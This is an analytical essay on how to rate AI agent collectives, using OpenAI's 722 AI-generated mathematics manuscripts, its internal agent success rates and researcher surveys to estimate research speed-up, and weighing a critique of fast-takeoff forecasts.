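On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts contain solutions to or progress on 372 of them (9%). *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the premium version of OpenAI's chatbot.

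Instances working separately probably produced most of the output, even though it looks like the work of a large institute. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the whole project took about 12,000 hours of work. One instance could have worked through the list in 500 days, or 4,000 instances could have finished it in an afternoon, and the papers would have been much the same. Using more instances saved time but probably didn't make any harder theorem provable.

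OpenAI's instances did some collective work, because two of the manuscripts relied on a construction from a third. To show that the instances could achieve more together than alone, OpenAI would need a theorem that many of them proved by building on each other's results, and that a single instance could not prove with the same total budget.

The 9% success rate is also easy to misread as poor performance. Lewis argues that for work such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is transformative and a higher one is a bonus. Failing at 91% of tasks would be unacceptable in an ordinary office job, but a mathematician who made progress on 372 open problems would be the most productive in history. Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems a large group of mathematicians would have solved with the same effort, so we can't use the result to place the model on a scale of collectives.

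A second attempt at the 3,628 remaining problems would show whether extra copies help. It would solve about 340 more if every attempt had the same 9% chance of success on every problem, and none if the model can solve only the problems it has already solved. The actual number is probably somewhere in between, and the second round would take less computing power than the first.

One way to measure how far copies share their failures is to give pairs of copies tasks with known answers. If each copy fails at 40% of the tasks and their failures are independent, both fail at 16%, so the second copy solves six in ten of the tasks that the first fails. If both instead fail at 36%, the second solves only one in ten.

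Errors can also spread from one paper to the next. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the error to one argument and the construction that the other two papers used. Anyone who found the error knew where else to look because the papers openly depended on each other, but there are no such links to follow when copies make the same mistake independently.

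A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and many of the results came with such a proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. If half of the 722 papers lacked a formal proof and each of those took a specialist 20 hours to check, checking them would take one person more than three and a half years, several times as long as the model took to produce all 372 results.

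Checkers can save most of this work by taking a random sample. If they examined 60 of the 372 groups of related results and found three with serious errors, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 14%. They should sample groups instead of single papers, because one error can ruin every paper in a group.

A rater also wants to know more than whether a collective's output is correct. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion." A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether other mathematicians will find the theorem useful. If a collective produces business strategies or government policies, a rater may have to wait years to find out whether they worked.

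### Finished tasks and faster research

OpenAI's second set of figures comes from ordinary work inside the company. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, separates inputs to research, such as agent use, from outputs, such as experiments and better models. The report's best-known figures are success rates. In October, for example, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, EconoTimes reports a success rate of 35%, up from 13% in March.

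Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These rates don't show how much faster the research went. Suppose that watching training runs takes 5% of the staff's time, writing this code takes 20%, and agents can't help with the rest. At OpenAI's success rates, agents would save 4% of the staff's time on the first job and 5% on the second. The researchers would get about 10% more done, and slightly more of that gain would come from the second job, despite its lower success rate.

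Success rates can also change for reasons other than ability. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, so the rate can stay flat even though the agents are doing far more. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its comparison between March and October.

Some of the benefit of AI comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how long the same tasks would have taken without it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data that she would never have spent several hours building herself. A measure of speed would count those hours as saved, even though she gained only a mildly useful display. According to VibecodedThis, the surveyed workers estimated that AI made their work worth 1.6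 to 2.1 times as much.

Other benefits never appear as agent tasks. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had stopped working. Fewer people came in 2026, apparently because they were asking agents instead, and one team ended its sessions.

OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent activity. As agents take over some jobs, the jobs they can't do take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. Researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the agents alone don't explain the record. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

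### Capable members, little progress

A collective could have excellent members, good tools and a large budget and still achieve little. A consultant to the AI Futures Project made this argument in a July 2026 critique of *AI 2040*. The group commissioned the critique but did not review it. The argument starts from the gap between AIs' test scores and their effect on the world. The consultant suggests that people 10 or 20 years ago, if shown today's benchmark scores, would have expected AIs with such scores to hold great political power, to have made far-reaching scientific discoveries, or at least to have eliminated much office work.

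The consultant considers three explanations. Neural networks may rely on memory more than people do, so they look more capable on tests that resemble their training data. Companies may also have slow steps in their work that limit what they gain from AI. The consultant favours the third explanation, that groups of capable individuals often fail to make progress. Psychology has had many brilliant and hard-working researchers, yet in recent decades they have built up little reliable knowledge of the mind, and many published findings have failed to replicate. Whole societies have also gone long periods without significant technological progress, despite having plenty of clever people.

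If this is right, forecasts of a fast takeoff leave out the ability to make contributions that build on one another, which no test of individuals measures. The consultant adds that evolution selected humans very strongly for cooperation. Such abilities have often been hard to reproduce in AI, even when it does well at things people find difficult, such as chess.

One of the scenario's authors replied that speeding up AI research inside AI companies is a real-world effect, probably the most important one, and that it is happening faster than almost anyone expected. AI companies' revenue had also grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. Another commenter thought the gap disappears if capability is measured by time horizon. If people had known that AIs in mid-2026 would have an 80% time horizon of three hours on software tasks, they would have predicted something like the $100 billion that AI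 companies earn from coding, not a transformed world. On this view, people were wrong about exams because they didn't realise that a fairly narrow system could pass them.

A single model can now pass almost every language and vision test from ten years ago. It isn't narrow by the standards of that time, but it can still be nowhere near taking over the world. Future systems could likewise pass the tests that seem decisive today and still be nowhere near a takeover.

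Newer AI results have weakened part of the original argument. Those that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the breakdown of fluid equations and faster methods of multiplying matrices, a calculation that computers do constantly. The proof alone is a far-reaching discovery. But in both fields, people or computers can check each result, so later work can safely build on it.

Mathematics seems to differ from psychology mainly in that a proved theorem stays proved, so the work of a thousand mathematicians adds up to progress. A thousand psychologists may spend years building on an effect that never existed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

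AI research falls between these cases. A laboratory can often find out within days whether a change to a small model helps, but may need a year to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. The consultant's argument is therefore stronger for choosing research directions than for writing and testing code. The argument is a good reason not to infer a collective's level from its members' scores, though it doesn't show that AI collectives will stagnate.

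### A rating for OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has published enough to attempt a rough rating of its AI workforce in the autumn of 2026. The most useful evidence comes from a hypothetical question in the November report. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents.

If the researchers are right, 60 people with these agents get as much done as 100 without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. To use the answer about computing power, a rater has to assume how much computing power matters to research. If it matters as much as labour, as Cotra assumed for research on algorithms, output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Agents that make up for losing 30% of the computing power must then make labour about 1.4 times as productive. By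 the same formula, making labour 1.4 to 1.7 times as productive raises research output by 20% to 30%.

| Question | Estimate | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the agents run? | 3 to 12 workdays for each human workday | the higher figure assumes that running time rose as fast as median spending after August |
| How often do they finish a task alone? | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks | the rate ranges from 25% to 79% by type of work |
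| How much more productive is the staff's labour? | 1.4 to 1.7 times | researchers' answers to a hypothetical question |
| How much more research gets done? | 1.2 to 1.3 times as much | assumes that labour and computing power matter equally |
| Could the agents replace the coding staff? | probably not | no published trial without people |
| Could they outperform a large research field at nearly everything? | almost certainly not | the mathematics model is far stronger in one field |

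The agents ran for at least three workdays for every day a researcher worked, but the researchers estimated that the agents were worth about two thirds of an extra colleague. Treating running time as a number of staff would therefore overrate the agents at least fourfold.

The estimates of productivity could easily be wrong. OpenAI's researchers may overrate their own product. On the other hand, researchers who lost the best agents might still have older ones, so their answers may leave out part of what AI contributes. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying Anthropic's rate of progress by 1.7, well above the 1.2 to 1.3 here. The two companies may differ, but the gap could just as well come from the methods.

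On Greenblatt's scale, a labour gain of 1.4 to 1.7 falls well short of a 3x AI. His baseline is staff with only the AI of January 2023, and the gain measured against that would be somewhat higher. The agents are also unlikely to qualify as an Automated Coder, because they fail three quarters of tasks in one important kind of coding and often need help with longer ones.

The biggest unknown in this rating is how much a larger workforce would add. OpenAI could find out by giving randomly chosen teams twice their usual agent budget for a few months, so that no team had to work without AI, and having people who don't know the budgets judge the results. If each further doubling helped as much as the first, a 5% gain in output from doubling the budget would imply a gain of about 18% from ten times as many agents, and a 30% gain would imply one of about 140%.
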